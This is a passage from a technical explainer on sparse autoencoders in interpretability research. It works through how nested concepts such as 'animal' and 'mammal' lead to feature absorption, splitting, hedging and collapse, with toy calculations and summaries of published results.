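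Overlap can help in this setting because words such as "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage. If their directions overlap, the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other. Overlap also allows smaller weights. The squared weights add up to roughly 10,000, the number of words, when every word has a full-length direction, but they need to add up to only 200, the number of dimensions, when the solution relies entirely on shared directions.

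Correlated concepts can therefore end up with overlapping directions, especially when the network has too few dimensions to keep all directions at right angles. When it has enough, the experiments by Elhage and colleagues suggest that the directions will be at right angles, as a and m are. Both groups studied small networks that only had to reproduce their input, and the correlated concepts were not strictly nested, since a passage can mention December without Christmas or Christmas without December.

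### The penalty as a belief about latents

The sparsity penalty is part of the training loss, so it affects every autoencoder regardless of what its users believe about concepts. Lubana and colleagues work out its implications by interpreting the loss in terms of probabilities, an approach that goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding in the 1990s.

Hold the decoder fixed and suppose that the data arise in two steps. First, each latent independently takes a value f_j of zero or more, with a probability density proportional to e^(−νf_j). This is a Laplace distribution restricted to non-negative values, under which small values are common and large ones rare. The decoder then turns these values into x_hat, and Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate gives the activation x. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the values f given x is proportional to

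exp(−‖x − x_hat‖² / 2σ²) × e^(−νf_1) × e^(−νf_2) × …

The most probable f is called the maximum a posteriori estimate. To find it, we can take the logarithm, reverse the sign and multiply by 2σ², which leaves a quantity to minimise:

‖x − x_hat‖² + 2σ²ν (f_1 + f_2 + …)

This is the loss of an L1 autoencoder with λ = 2σ²ν. Taking the logarithm turned a product over latents into a sum. Conversely, a penalty that is a sum over latents corresponds to a prior (a distribution over f before we see x) that is a product over latents, so the latents are independent under that prior.

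Nested concepts violate this prior's independence assumption. Suppose we gave it the true rates of 25% and 5% but kept independence, and measured the length of a description in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Describing a dog as both an animal and a mammal would take −log₂ 0.0125 ≈ 6.3 bits, whereas the true probability gives −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits. The extra two bits encode "animal", which "mammal" already implies. The penalty in a real autoencoder is cruder still, because λ is the same for every latent. An "animal" latent active at a given strength incurs the same penalty on a dog, where "mammal" makes it redundant, as on a trout, where it adds information.

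*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that if each latent fires for only one feature, and the features occupy subspaces at right angles to one another, the loss splits into a separate term for each feature. Each term depends on how often its feature occurs, but not on how often features occur together. In the working example, the latents for a and m average 0.3 active per input whether the two concepts are nested or independent. But nesting allows a rival solution with fewer active latents, because one latent for the whole of a + m can serve every mammal. If the concepts were independent, 3.75% of inputs would contain m without a, and that latent would not fit them.

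The result varies somewhat with the type of autoencoder. JumpReLU's L0 penalty is also a sum over latents, so the same reasoning applies. Lubana and colleagues show that TopK's limit of k active latents corresponds to a prior under which every set of k latents is equally likely. The latents are then not strictly independent, since each one that fires makes the others less likely to fire, but "animal" is still no more likely to accompany "mammal" than any other latent is. The same is true of BatchTopK.

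The Bayesian reading describes the loss, but a trained autoencoder may not minimise it. Its encoder has to compute f in a single pass and may miss the most probable values, which Mencattini and colleagues call the amortisation gap. The data can also override the prior. Two latents can fire together on every mammal if the reconstruction would otherwise be worse, so a false prior does the most damage where several descriptions reconstruct the data equally well.

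### Neighbouring tokens and patches

The training loss is also a sum over inputs, so by the same reasoning its prior makes the latents on one token independent of those on the tokens around it. Lubana and colleagues argue that language violates this assumption. In the two language models they measured, a context of 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. The activations also occupied more dimensions as a text went on, whereas the prior implies that the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position.

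Mencattini and colleagues apply this argument to vision models, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. Shuffling the patches along with their latents doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't favour using one "grass" latent across a whole lawn over using a different latent on each patch. In the vision model DINOv2, they found that a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

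They then built an autoencoder whose loss links neighbouring patches. On synthetic data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than a standard autoencoder in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, they compared the best latent for each labelled class with a linear probe, using F1, which counts both false alarms and misses. The TopK version reached 65.4% of the probe's score, up from 57.5%, but reconstruction got worse.

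This result is evidence about spatial structure and does not carry over to nested concepts, although the fault that the new loss was designed to repair looks similar. A "grass" latent that does not fire on some patches of a lawn resembles an "animal" latent that does not fire on dogs. But nesting is a relation within a single activation. A dog gives a + m whatever the neighbouring patches contain, and every mammal would still be an animal if we drew every input in the working example independently. The new loss links the values of one latent across patches but not the values of different latents on one patch, so its prior still treats "animal" and "mammal" as independent.

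### When two concepts never come apart

Suppose that every animal in the data were a mammal. Each activation would then be either a + m or zero. Two latents with decoder directions a and m would reconstruct the data exactly, but so would two latents that supplied a + 0.3m and 0.7m, or a single latent that pointed along a + m. More data of the same kind would not help reconstruction separate a from m, because every nonzero activation is the same point. The penalty is lower for the single latent, because one latent is active with a value of √2, rather than two with values that add up to 2. Peng and colleagues point out more generally that no method can disentangle two features that always occur together in the data.

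Now put the trout back. A single latent along a + m can reconstruct a trout only as (a + m)/2, with a squared error of 0.5, so the autoencoder has a reason to represent a separately. The data no longer lie on one line, and separation has become possible. But a trout contains no m, so it does not show how to divide up a dog. Applied to a dog, an identity that Peng and colleagues discuss gives a whole family of exact answers:

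a + m = (1 + λ)a + (m − λa)

Here λ is a number unrelated to the penalty weight. The "animal" latent supplies the first term and the "mammal" latent the second. A trout is represented by a for every λ. Setting λ to 0 gives the intended solution. At λ = 0.5, the "animal" latent fires at 1.5 on dogs and the "mammal" latent subtracts the extra 0.5a. At λ = −0.5, the "mammal" latent supplies half of a along with m. At λ = −1, it supplies all of a + m, and the "animal" latent does not fire on dogs.

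Peng and colleagues allow only λ of zero or more. In their theory a child can be more strongly present than its parent, so with a negative λ the parent's latent might have to be negative. When λ is zero or more, both latents fire on exactly the inputs where their concepts occur, even though the directions and strengths are not unique. In the working example both concepts have strength 1, so λ can go down to −1, and at −1 the firing pattern changes too.

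An input with m and no a would settle the question. It would rule out every negative λ, because the "animal" latent would need a negative value to cancel the unwanted part of a, and it would make every positive λ require an extra active latent. But this input would be a mammal that is not an animal, which has probability zero in the table above. The argument about "sidewalktree" worked because trees and sidewalks each appear alone, whereas here only the parent does. The main recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues formally requires that whenever one feature of a pair is present, the other is absent with at least some fixed probability. "Mammal" is absent 80% of the time when "animal" is present, but "animal" is never absent when "mammal" is present, so the pair fails this requirement.

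A latent for a therefore helps the autoencoder reconstruct the occasional non-mammal, but using it on dogs brings no benefit. Reconstruction is equally good for every λ ≥ −1, so the sparsity penalty determines λ. L0 is lowest at λ = −1 because each dog then needs only one active latent.

A second theorem by Peng and colleagues shows a case where reconstruction does help. It covers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child present whenever the parent is, and it requires the strengths of parent and child to vary enough to produce many combinations. If "animal" and "mammal" vary in strength separately, dogs spread out over the plane of a and m, and a single latent along a + m cannot reconstruct them all. Birds spread out over the plane of a and b, which shares only the line of a with the first plane. For families that are common enough, the theorem guarantees latents whose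 firing closely matches the parent and each child. It assumes a dictionary with nearly the lowest possible reconstruction error and enough active latents for both parent and child, with no penalty for using them. In the working example, every dog gives the same point, so a merged latent adds no reconstruction error. In a real model, the error added by merging depends on how much the strength of "mammal" varies relative to that of "animal".

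## Feature absorption: how the child's latent takes over the parent's direction

Feature absorption, as Chanin and colleagues use the term, is complete when the "mammal" latent supplies all of a + m and the "animal" latent does not activate on mammals. They proved, for one family of weights, that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as an autoencoder approaches complete absorption.

### Moving the animal direction from one latent to the other

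The proof makes the same assumptions as the working example, and its encoder and decoder have no constant terms. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the animal direction has moved to the "mammal" latent:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" | a − δm | a |
| "mammal" | m | m + δa |

At δ = 0, these are the intended latents. As δ grows, the "animal" encoder direction gains a negative amount of m, so mammals activate that latent less. The "mammal" decoder direction gains an equal positive amount of a, which compensates for the reduced "animal" activation.

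On a trout, whose activation is a, the values of the two latents are

(a − δm) · a = 1 and m · a = 0

and the reconstruction is a. On a dog, whose activation is a + m, they are

(a − δm) · (a + m) = 1 − δ and m · (a + m) = 1

and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)a + (m + δa) = a + m. On a brick both values are zero. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. Only an input with m alone, which nesting rules out, would add an error (of δ²).

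The L1 cost is the sum of the values, which is 1 on a trout and 2 − δ on a dog. If p11 is the share of inputs with both concepts and p10 the share with "animal" only, the average cost is

p11(2 − δ) + p10

With p11 = 0.05 and p10 = 0.20, the sparsity loss falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. The slope is −p11, so more absorption lowers the loss as long as the child ever occurs. The penalty's weight doesn't change the sign of the slope, because there is no reconstruction error to offset the reduction.

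### The length of the child's decoder

The proof lets the "mammal" latent's decoder column grow longer as absorption increases. The column, m + δa, has length √(1 + δ²), which reaches 1.41 at full absorption, whereas L1 autoencoders usually hold every decoder column at length 1. Part of the reduction in the sparsity penalty in the proof therefore comes from the longer column.

With a decoder column of length 1, the "mammal" latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) on a dog to supply the same vector. The average cost becomes

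p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p10

This correction is added here and is not part of the published proof. It changes the numbers as follows:

| δ | "animal" latent on a dog | "mammal" latent on a dog | Average L1 in the proof | Average L1 with unit-length decoders | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

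The two columns of latent values assume unit-length decoders. The corrected loss decreases throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds, but the total decrease is about 0.029 instead of 0.05.

Some autoencoders let the column lengths vary and multiply each value in the penalty by the length of its column. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this version has the same optimal solutions as the unit-length version, up to rescaling. The corrected figures therefore apply to both.

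### Solutions outside the family

Chanin and colleagues compare weights within a single family, so a quite different set of weights might give a still lower average total activation. For the working example, a short argument (again not theirs) rules this out as long as reconstruction is exact. The decoder adds up vectors of length 1, each multiplied by an activation of zero or more. The sum can't be longer than the total of those activations, just as a walk can't end further from its start than the distance walked. The total activation is therefore at least 1 for a trout and at least √2, the length of a + m, for a dog. The average is at least 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.271, which is exactly the average under full absorption.

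The intended latents reach a + m by going along a and then along m, two sides of a square, while the absorbed latent goes along the diagonal. The path is shortest only if every latent that fires on a dog points along a + m, so a latent that points along a must not fire.

Restoring the decoder's constant vector would not help. Dorrell shows that under exact reconstruction the best constant is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. Since 75% of the activations in the example are zero, that point is zero.

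The diagonal a + m is also shorter than the combined lengths of a and m when the concepts are independent. But some inputs then contain m alone, and two latents can't have a separate decoder direction for each of a, m and a + m. An autoencoder with an extra latent could merge independent concepts in the same way.

Dorrell gives a more general result that does not depend on particular firing rates or require the concepts to be orthogonal. The result is a condition that any local optimum of the L1 loss must meet, assuming an ideal encoder that finds the best latent values for every input. For a pair of latents, the condition depends on how the second varies across the inputs on which the first is inactive. If the second fires only when the first does, it is zero on all those inputs, and the condition fails unless the two decoder directions are identical.

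Making "animal" and "mammal" more or less alike would change the size of the incentive for absorption but not remove it, unless their directions became colinear. To show this, we repeat the δ calculation for two unit decoder directions whose cosine is c. Moving a small amount δ of the parent's direction into the child's decoder lowers the parent's value by δ for each unit of the child's activation. It also lengthens the child's decoder by about cδ, so the child's value must rise by about cδ when the decoder is rescaled to unit length. The sum of the two values therefore falls by (1 − c)δ, which is positive for every angle except zero. For a and m, c is 0 and the sum falls by δ, the same as the slope at the start of the proof.

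After full absorption, the "animal" and "mammal" latents never fire together. Among inputs where the "animal" latent is inactive, the "mammal" latent now varies, firing on dogs but not on bricks, so the condition holds. Dorrell describes absorption as turning a nested pair into mutually exclusive categories, which this kind of training can keep stable.

Peng and colleagues guarantee separate latents for parent and child when the two concepts' strengths vary enough, but their guarantee does not include a penalty on firing. Under an L1 penalty, the intended pair is unstable even with this much variation. The result may be only partial absorption, in which the "animal" latent still fires weakly on some mammals.

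Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and a real encoder is not ideal, so Dorrell checked whether the condition holds in an ordinary L1 autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. Among the 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, none of the 14 million pairs violated the condition on text like the training data. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and these tended to involve nested latents. The absence of nested firing therefore seems to reflect the autoencoder's training data and need not hold on other text.

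### Whether better training would help

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) also trace absorption to nested concepts, but they present it as a point where training gets stuck. In their example, the parent "dog" is present exactly when one of four breeds is. They prove that if one latent can fire on all the breeds, at least one breed can have its own latent while the first latent fires on the rest.

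Another of their theorems covers firing patterns in which each feature activates one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. If an encoder can produce such a pattern, there is a partial minimum with that pattern and some remaining error. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the error as long as the firing pattern stays the same, but changing both together might.

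If absorption were only a local minimum where training gets stuck, better training should reduce it, perhaps by resampling, which gives latents that never fire a new starting point. But if absorption has the lowest loss, as the sparsity argument implies, better training makes it more likely. In the working example, the loss slopes downward at δ = 0, so an autoencoder that started with exactly the intended latents would drift away from them.

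The theory of Tang and colleagues does not contradict this, because their simplified loss has no sparsity penalty and counts only inputs on which a single feature occurs alone. The direction m never occurs alone, so the simplified loss does not determine how the latents divide a + m. They found that resampling lowered the training loss of an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not report whether absorption also fell.

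### Toy experiments

Training may not find a solution just because it has a lower loss. Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature occurred on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, always at strength 1. They trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on 100 million activations.

When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one feature, with the correct encoder and decoder directions. In the next test, the second feature (the child) occurred only together with the first (the parent), at the same overall rate of 5%, as in the working example. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but now fired only when the child was absent. The child's latent still detected only the child, but its decoder direction became a mixture of the parent and child directions.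 The other two features remained independent, and the autoencoder recovered them as well as before.

The firing strengths also fit the corrected calculation. In a run with these settings, the child's latent fired at 1.42, close to √2, on an input with both features, and the parent's latent did not fire. The penalty's weight was only 0.00003, which is enough when all the candidate solutions reconstruct the data equally well.

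Absorption does not need perfect nesting either. In another version, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. With a penalty weight of 0.005, the parent's latent still fired on inputs with both features, though less strongly than on the parent alone. At 0.02 it did not fire on inputs with both, and the child's latent fired at 1.40 on them and at 0.70 on the child alone. If the child's decoder points along a + m, an activation of 0.70 reconstructs m as roughly (a + m)/2, with a squared error of about 0.5. A strong penalty can outweigh this error when few inputs contain the child alone, so those inputs do not always prevent absorption.

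Chanin and colleagues also found the same absorption pattern in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 term. For this test they used 12 features at right angles to each other. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten independently on 15% of all inputs.

The limit on active latents explains why. The paper gives it as k = 2 in the text and k = 12 in a caption, but 12 would be no limit at all for an autoencoder with one latent per feature, so 2 is presumably right. Here is the average number of latents needed per input:

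- Without absorption: 0.40 for the parent, 0.24 for the child and 1.50 for the rest, or 2.14 in total.
- With absorption: 0.16 for the parent alone, 0.24 for parent and child together and 1.50 for the rest, or 1.90 in total.

Only the second total fits within a limit of 2. An autoencoder with the intended latents would have to drop about 0.14 of them per input, adding a squared error of 1 for each, while one with absorption could reconstruct everything. Absorption therefore improves reconstruction itself in a BatchTopK autoencoder.

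A JumpReLU autoencoder penalises L0, which in the table above stays at 0.30 until δ reaches 1 and then drops to 0.25. Increasing δ only part of the way to 1 doesn't reduce this penalty, which could make absorption harder to learn, but JumpReLU's thresholds lower the δ required. With a threshold of 0.3, an encoder direction of a − 0.8m is enough to turn off the "animal" latent on a dog, because its value there would be 0.2, below the threshold.

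### A hole in the encoder and a clean decoder

Full absorption leaves each latent with one direction that matches its label and one that does not:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Fires on | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | a − m | animals that are not mammals | a |
| "mammal" | m | mammals | a + m |

For both latents, the cosine between encoder and decoder direction is 0.71. With the intended latents it would be 1.

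The "animal" latent fires on only 80% of the inputs that contain an animal, which is easy to miss. Its decoder direction is exactly the model's direction for "animal", and every passage that activates it is about an animal, so a label based on those passages would also be "animal". Reading them would not reveal the missing 20%. The latent misses more inputs with each additional child concept that gets its own latent. If "bird" had one, with b for what "bird" adds to "animal", the "animal" encoder direction would become a − m − b, and the latent would not fire on birds either.

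The "mammal" latent has the opposite fault. It detects mammals perfectly, but it adds the whole concept vector a + m to the reconstruction. Ablating it on "dog" therefore removes the animal direction a along with m. If the model then stopped predicting things that are true of all animals, a researcher could wrongly conclude that those predictions depended on what is specific to mammals.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder could help to detect absorption, but caution that it may have other causes. Superposition can also produce a mismatch. The absorbed "animal" encoder direction is at right angles to its neighbour's vector, since (a − m) · (a + m) = 0, just as the best detector for "cat" was at right angles to the vector for "happy". If the model really stored two features as a and a + m, the weights would be the same as under absorption between a and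 m, so the weights alone aren't enough to tell which case it is.

### Why tying the two directions helps

Absorption can occur only if a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, so one remedy is to tie them by using the same vector for both. The intended latents already meet this requirement, since the animal latent uses a for both directions and the mammal latent uses m.

If we tie the absorbed latents' encoder directions to their decoder directions, a and (a + m)/√2, they reconstruct inputs incorrectly. On a dog, the first latent fires at 1 and the second at √2, so the reconstruction is a + (a + m) = 2a + m, which counts "animal" twice. On a trout, the second latent now fires too, at 0.71, and the reconstruction is 1.5a + 0.5m. The squared error is 1 for the dog and 0.5 for the trout. The L1 penalty is also higher, because more latents fire.

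In toy models with the same firing rates, tied autoencoders recover parent and child without absorption. They also do so in superposition, with ten features in nine dimensions and cosines of around 0.1 between them, but they no longer reconstruct the input perfectly. A tied encoder can't avoid interference by tilting away from overlapping features, the way the detector for "cat" did.

Tying does not rule out absorption in general, however. In the working example, the tied directions (a − m)/√2 and (a + m)/√2 are at right angles and reconstruct both animals exactly. A trout activates both latents at 0.71, but a dog activates only the second, at 1.41, so the first latent again fails to activate on mammals. The L1 penalty for this pair is √2 for every animal, which averages 0.354 over all inputs in the example, against 0.30 for the intended latents. The intended latents have a penalty of 1 +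 r per animal, where r is the share of animals that are mammals (20% in the toy models). This pair therefore has the lower penalty once r exceeds √2 − 1, or about 41%.

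## Splitting, hedging and collapse into the parent

Under absorption, an autoencoder has both an "animal" latent and a "mammal" latent, but the "animal" latent fails to activate on some animals. The shared component a can also be assigned to the wrong latent because one of the two latents is missing. In feature splitting, there is no "animal" latent, and the latents for mammals, birds and fish each include their own copy of a. In feature hedging, there is no "mammal" latent, and the "animal" latent includes part of m. In collapse, the "animal" latent represents every kind of animal, and the reconstruction omits m.

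| | Cause | "Animal" latent: encoder; decoder | "Mammal" latent: encoder; decoder | With more latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Sparsity penalty | a − m; a | m; a + m | Gets worse |
| Splitting | Sparsity penalty, when specific latents cover every animal | none | m; a + m | Produces more and narrower latents |
| Hedging | Reconstruction error, when latents are too few | 0.97a + 0.23m; the same | none | Gets better |
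| Collapse | Sparsity penalty, when several kinds of animal are present at once | a; a | none | Stays the same, in theory |

The contrast between absorption and hedging comes from *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). The vectors are those of the working example, ignoring length, except for splitting, which needs a slightly different example.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" after training autoencoders of several sizes on the same model. The autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings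 and found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

These distinctions also affect the model's predictions. The digit latent supports a digit as the next token less strongly, which makes sense because two consecutive digits usually form a single token. Splitting can therefore reveal real structure that the smaller autoencoder did not separate.

In the working example, a trout gives a alone, so the autoencoder always needs some latent for a. Suppose instead that every animal is a mammal, a bird or a fish, and that a trout gives a + f, where f is at right angles to a, m and b. An autoencoder with one general latent and three specific ones activates two latents per animal. An autoencoder with three latents, along a + m, a + b and a + f, activates one. Both reconstruct every animal exactly, but the second is sparser and needs one fewer latent.

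Absorption has the same result once every kind of animal has its own latent. The "animal" latent then never fires, and training can reuse it for something else.

*A is for Absorption* calls absorption a "problematic form of feature-splitting". The problem is that absorption makes a latent's label misleading. A researcher finds a latent that looks like "animal", with no warning that it doesn't fire on mammals. After a clean split, there is no "animal" latent to find, but the latents for mammals, birds and fish all fire on the inputs their labels describe.

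Feature splitting and absorption can be hard to tell apart at first, because a latent can miss inputs in either case. Bricken and colleagues studied one of the three base64 latents in detail and noticed that it missed some base64 strings before they explained the other two. To tell which error is present, one has to check whether a general latent survives and whether the latents that fire in its place divide the concept sensibly.

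Splitting is harmless if the specific latents cover the whole parent concept and the researcher treats them as a set. The researcher can then find animals by checking whether any of the three latents fires. Splitting is also harmless if the researcher is only interested in mammals. It does harm when someone mistakes one of the latents for the whole parent concept, for example by ablating the "mammal" latent to remove "animal" from the model. Collecting all the latents can be laborious, since one of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts. The latents also don't form a neat tree, because they can merge as well as split when the autoencoder grows.

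Bricken and colleagues are not very concerned about splitting. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features and that a small autoencoder summarizes it. If so, choosing the right number of latents matters less than it seems. Chanin and colleagues count even interpretable splitting against an autoencoder, because they want it to represent the general concept as well.

### Hedging with a single latent

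Take the working example again, with trout at a, and give the autoencoder only one latent. Let the unit vector l be both its encoder and its decoder direction, and leave out the constants. The latent fires at l · x, so the reconstruction is (l · x)l and the squared error is

‖x‖² − (l · x)²

The length of x does not depend on l, so the best l is the one that makes the average of (l · x)² as large as possible. Write l as ua + wm. A trout has l · x = u and a dog has l · x = u + w, so the average is

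0.20u² + 0.05(u + w)² = 0.25u² + 0.10uw + 0.05w²

The right-hand side corresponds to the matrix [[0.25, 0.05], [0.05, 0.05]]. The unit vector that gives the highest average is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, about 0.262. This eigenvector is about 0.97a + 0.23m.

| Direction of the latent | Value on a trout | Value on a dog | Error on a trout | Error on a dog | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
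| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 0.97a + 0.23m | 0.97 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.038 |

Mixing in some of m makes the reconstruction slightly worse for trout and much better for dogs, and it lowers the average error by about 24%. The penalty does almost nothing to prevent this. The latent still fires on the same inputs, so L0 does not change, and its average value rises only from 0.250 to 0.255. With an L1 weight of 0.1, the penalty rises by about 0.0005, while reconstruction error falls by 0.012.

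The mixed direction is close to the average animal, which in these data is a + 0.2m. The latent still detects every animal, but it fires most strongly on mammals. Someone labelling it from its strongest activations would see only mammals and could easily call it "mammal".

Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent autoencoder on data with the same rates for parent and child, leaving the encoder and decoder untied and keeping the constants. The child's component was still about a quarter as large as the parent's in both the encoder and decoder directions, close to the 0.24 that the eigenvector gives. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove the child's component.

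Hedging also occurs between concepts that are correlated but not nested. In one experiment, a second feature appeared on 20% of inputs with the first feature and on 10% of inputs without it. The latent for the first feature mixed in some of the second when the L1 penalty was weak. A strong penalty prevented this, because a mixed latent would also have fired on inputs that contained only the second feature. When the second feature was less common with the first than without it, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this.

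Even when the two features were independent, the decoder's constant vector included the direction of the feature that had no latent, with a weight equal to that feature's firing rate of 20%. Chanin and colleagues compare the constant vector to a feature that is always on, which makes it a parent of every other feature.

Adding a second latent eliminated hedging in the experiments with correlated features, but with nested features it produces absorption instead. Making an autoencoder narrower to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging, while making it wider reduces hedging but increases absorption.

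### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an "animal" latent contains some of m because "mammal" has no latent, adding a latent for "mammal" should remove that part. In the working example, the decoder direction would go from 0.97a + 0.23m back to a. Absorption would change only the encoder direction of the "animal" latent, so the researchers measured changes in the decoder.

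To measure hedging, researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b with 250 million tokens, then copied each one and added 64 latents to the copy. They trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. For each original latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions and measured how much of that difference lay in the space spanned by the 64 new directions. They subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions, then averaged over the original latents to get the hedging degree.

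On Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree was highest in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. The number of active latents had a much smaller effect, although BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more when very few latents were active. BatchTopK autoencoders also hedged more than L1 autoencoders in general, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages mixing in positively correlated features.

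These results fit the toy model, but the measure is less specific than its name suggests. It measures how far a decoder direction moved within the space of the new latents, regardless of whether the direction gained or lost a component, so splitting could also raise it. If a general latent along a + (m + b + f)/3 becomes a latent for only birds and fish because a new latent now covers mammals, its decoder direction also loses its m component.

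In a case study of what the measure picks up, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on references to CSS, the style files of web pages. Among the existing latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link CSS files, lost the most of this new direction. They interpret "rel" as the parent and CSS as the child, since "rel" can also link other kinds of file. This is a single example, and a text can mention CSS without "rel", so the two may be correlated rather than nested.

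*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested autoencoders on a larger scale, using artificial data with known features. The data contained 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features belonged to hierarchies. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents. In the best type of autoencoder, latents detected their closest features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but made detection slightly worse, as expected from hedging. Hedging is unlikely to explain the whole gap between latents and probes, because the data also included superposition and nested features. The features were linear by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the gap.

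### Too few active latents

An autoencoder can have enough latents and still hedge if too few of them may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder limited to an average of 2 active latents per input learned all five correctly. With a limit of 1.8, training started at the correct solution but moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlation was negative, they mixed in a negative amount of it.

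A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. With L0 limited to 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. The paper proves that when the limit is below the true L0, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the error. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this range would lead them to reject the correct one.

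A limit that was too high did less damage than one that was too low. Many latents were still correct at 18, while none were at 5. An autoencoder whose limit was lowered from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, but one whose limit was raised from 2 to 11 kept many of its mixed latents.

For a nested pair, a low limit on active latents favours absorption rather than hedging, because absorption needs fewer active latents than the intended solution.

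*Sparse but Wrong* uses the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions to find a suitable L0 for a real model. Mixing should make latents more alike, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes built from the latents worked best near the same point. Many public autoencoders have an L0 under 100, which is too low according to the paper.

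The paper acknowledges that the measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. For nested concepts, absorption raises the cosine between the parent and child decoder directions, so the measure would penalise it. But the measure would also penalise the correct directions if a model really stored "mammal" as a single feature along a + m.

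### Collapse

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "absorption" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means in *A is for Absorption*. In *HiPACE*, the term means that the parent's latent represents the children, which have no latents of their own. This section calls that "collapse" to avoid confusion.

They derive when collapse is cheaper than representing each child. Let each child's concept vector be a + αr, where r is a unit vector of its own at right angles to a and to the other children's r, and α is the length of the difference vector. In the working example α is 1. If k children are present at once, they assume that the activation is the sum of their concept vectors:

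x = ka + α(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k)

The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. An autoencoder with one latent per child reconstructs x exactly at a cost of λk. An autoencoder with only a latent along a fires it at strength k. It misses k pieces of length α at right angles to one another, so its error is α²k and its total cost is α²k + λ. Collapse is cheaper when

α²k + λ < λk, or λ > α²k/(k − 1)

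With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two children and 1.25 for five, and it approaches 1 as k grows.

For k = 1, the condition becomes α² + λ < λ, which is never true, so an activation for "dog" alone has no threshold, however strong the penalty. In that case, a single latent along a + m gives a lower loss. This is the "mammal" latent of an autoencoder with absorption in the original sense. For an ordinary animal word, the calculation by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion as the absorption proof.

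Collapse could still matter when one activation represents several kinds of animal, for example at the end of a list. But the formula counts the animal direction once for each child. A dog and a bird together give 2a + m + b under the formula, but would give a + m + b in the working example, where no strength exceeds 1. Experiments are needed to find out which of these a language model does.

The comparison also covers only two kinds of autoencoder. If the latents along a and m are fixed, firing the "mammal" latent on a dog adds a penalty of λ and removes an error of α². The latent therefore stops reducing the total loss once λ reaches α², even with only one child. Zhang and colleagues apply this lower threshold to Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small groups of latents inside larger ones, assuming that training fixes the first latent along a.

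They checked the main formula on artificial data for 30 combinations of family size and α². The observed threshold was within 15% of the predicted one every time, with a median error of 2.6%. This is mostly a check on the arithmetic, because they calculated the loss of both options for each sample without training anything. They also trained TopK autoencoders on 16 combinations, and 12 matched the prediction to within one active latent. The other four had families of 16 children and kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences.

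### The WordNet tests on Pythia-160m

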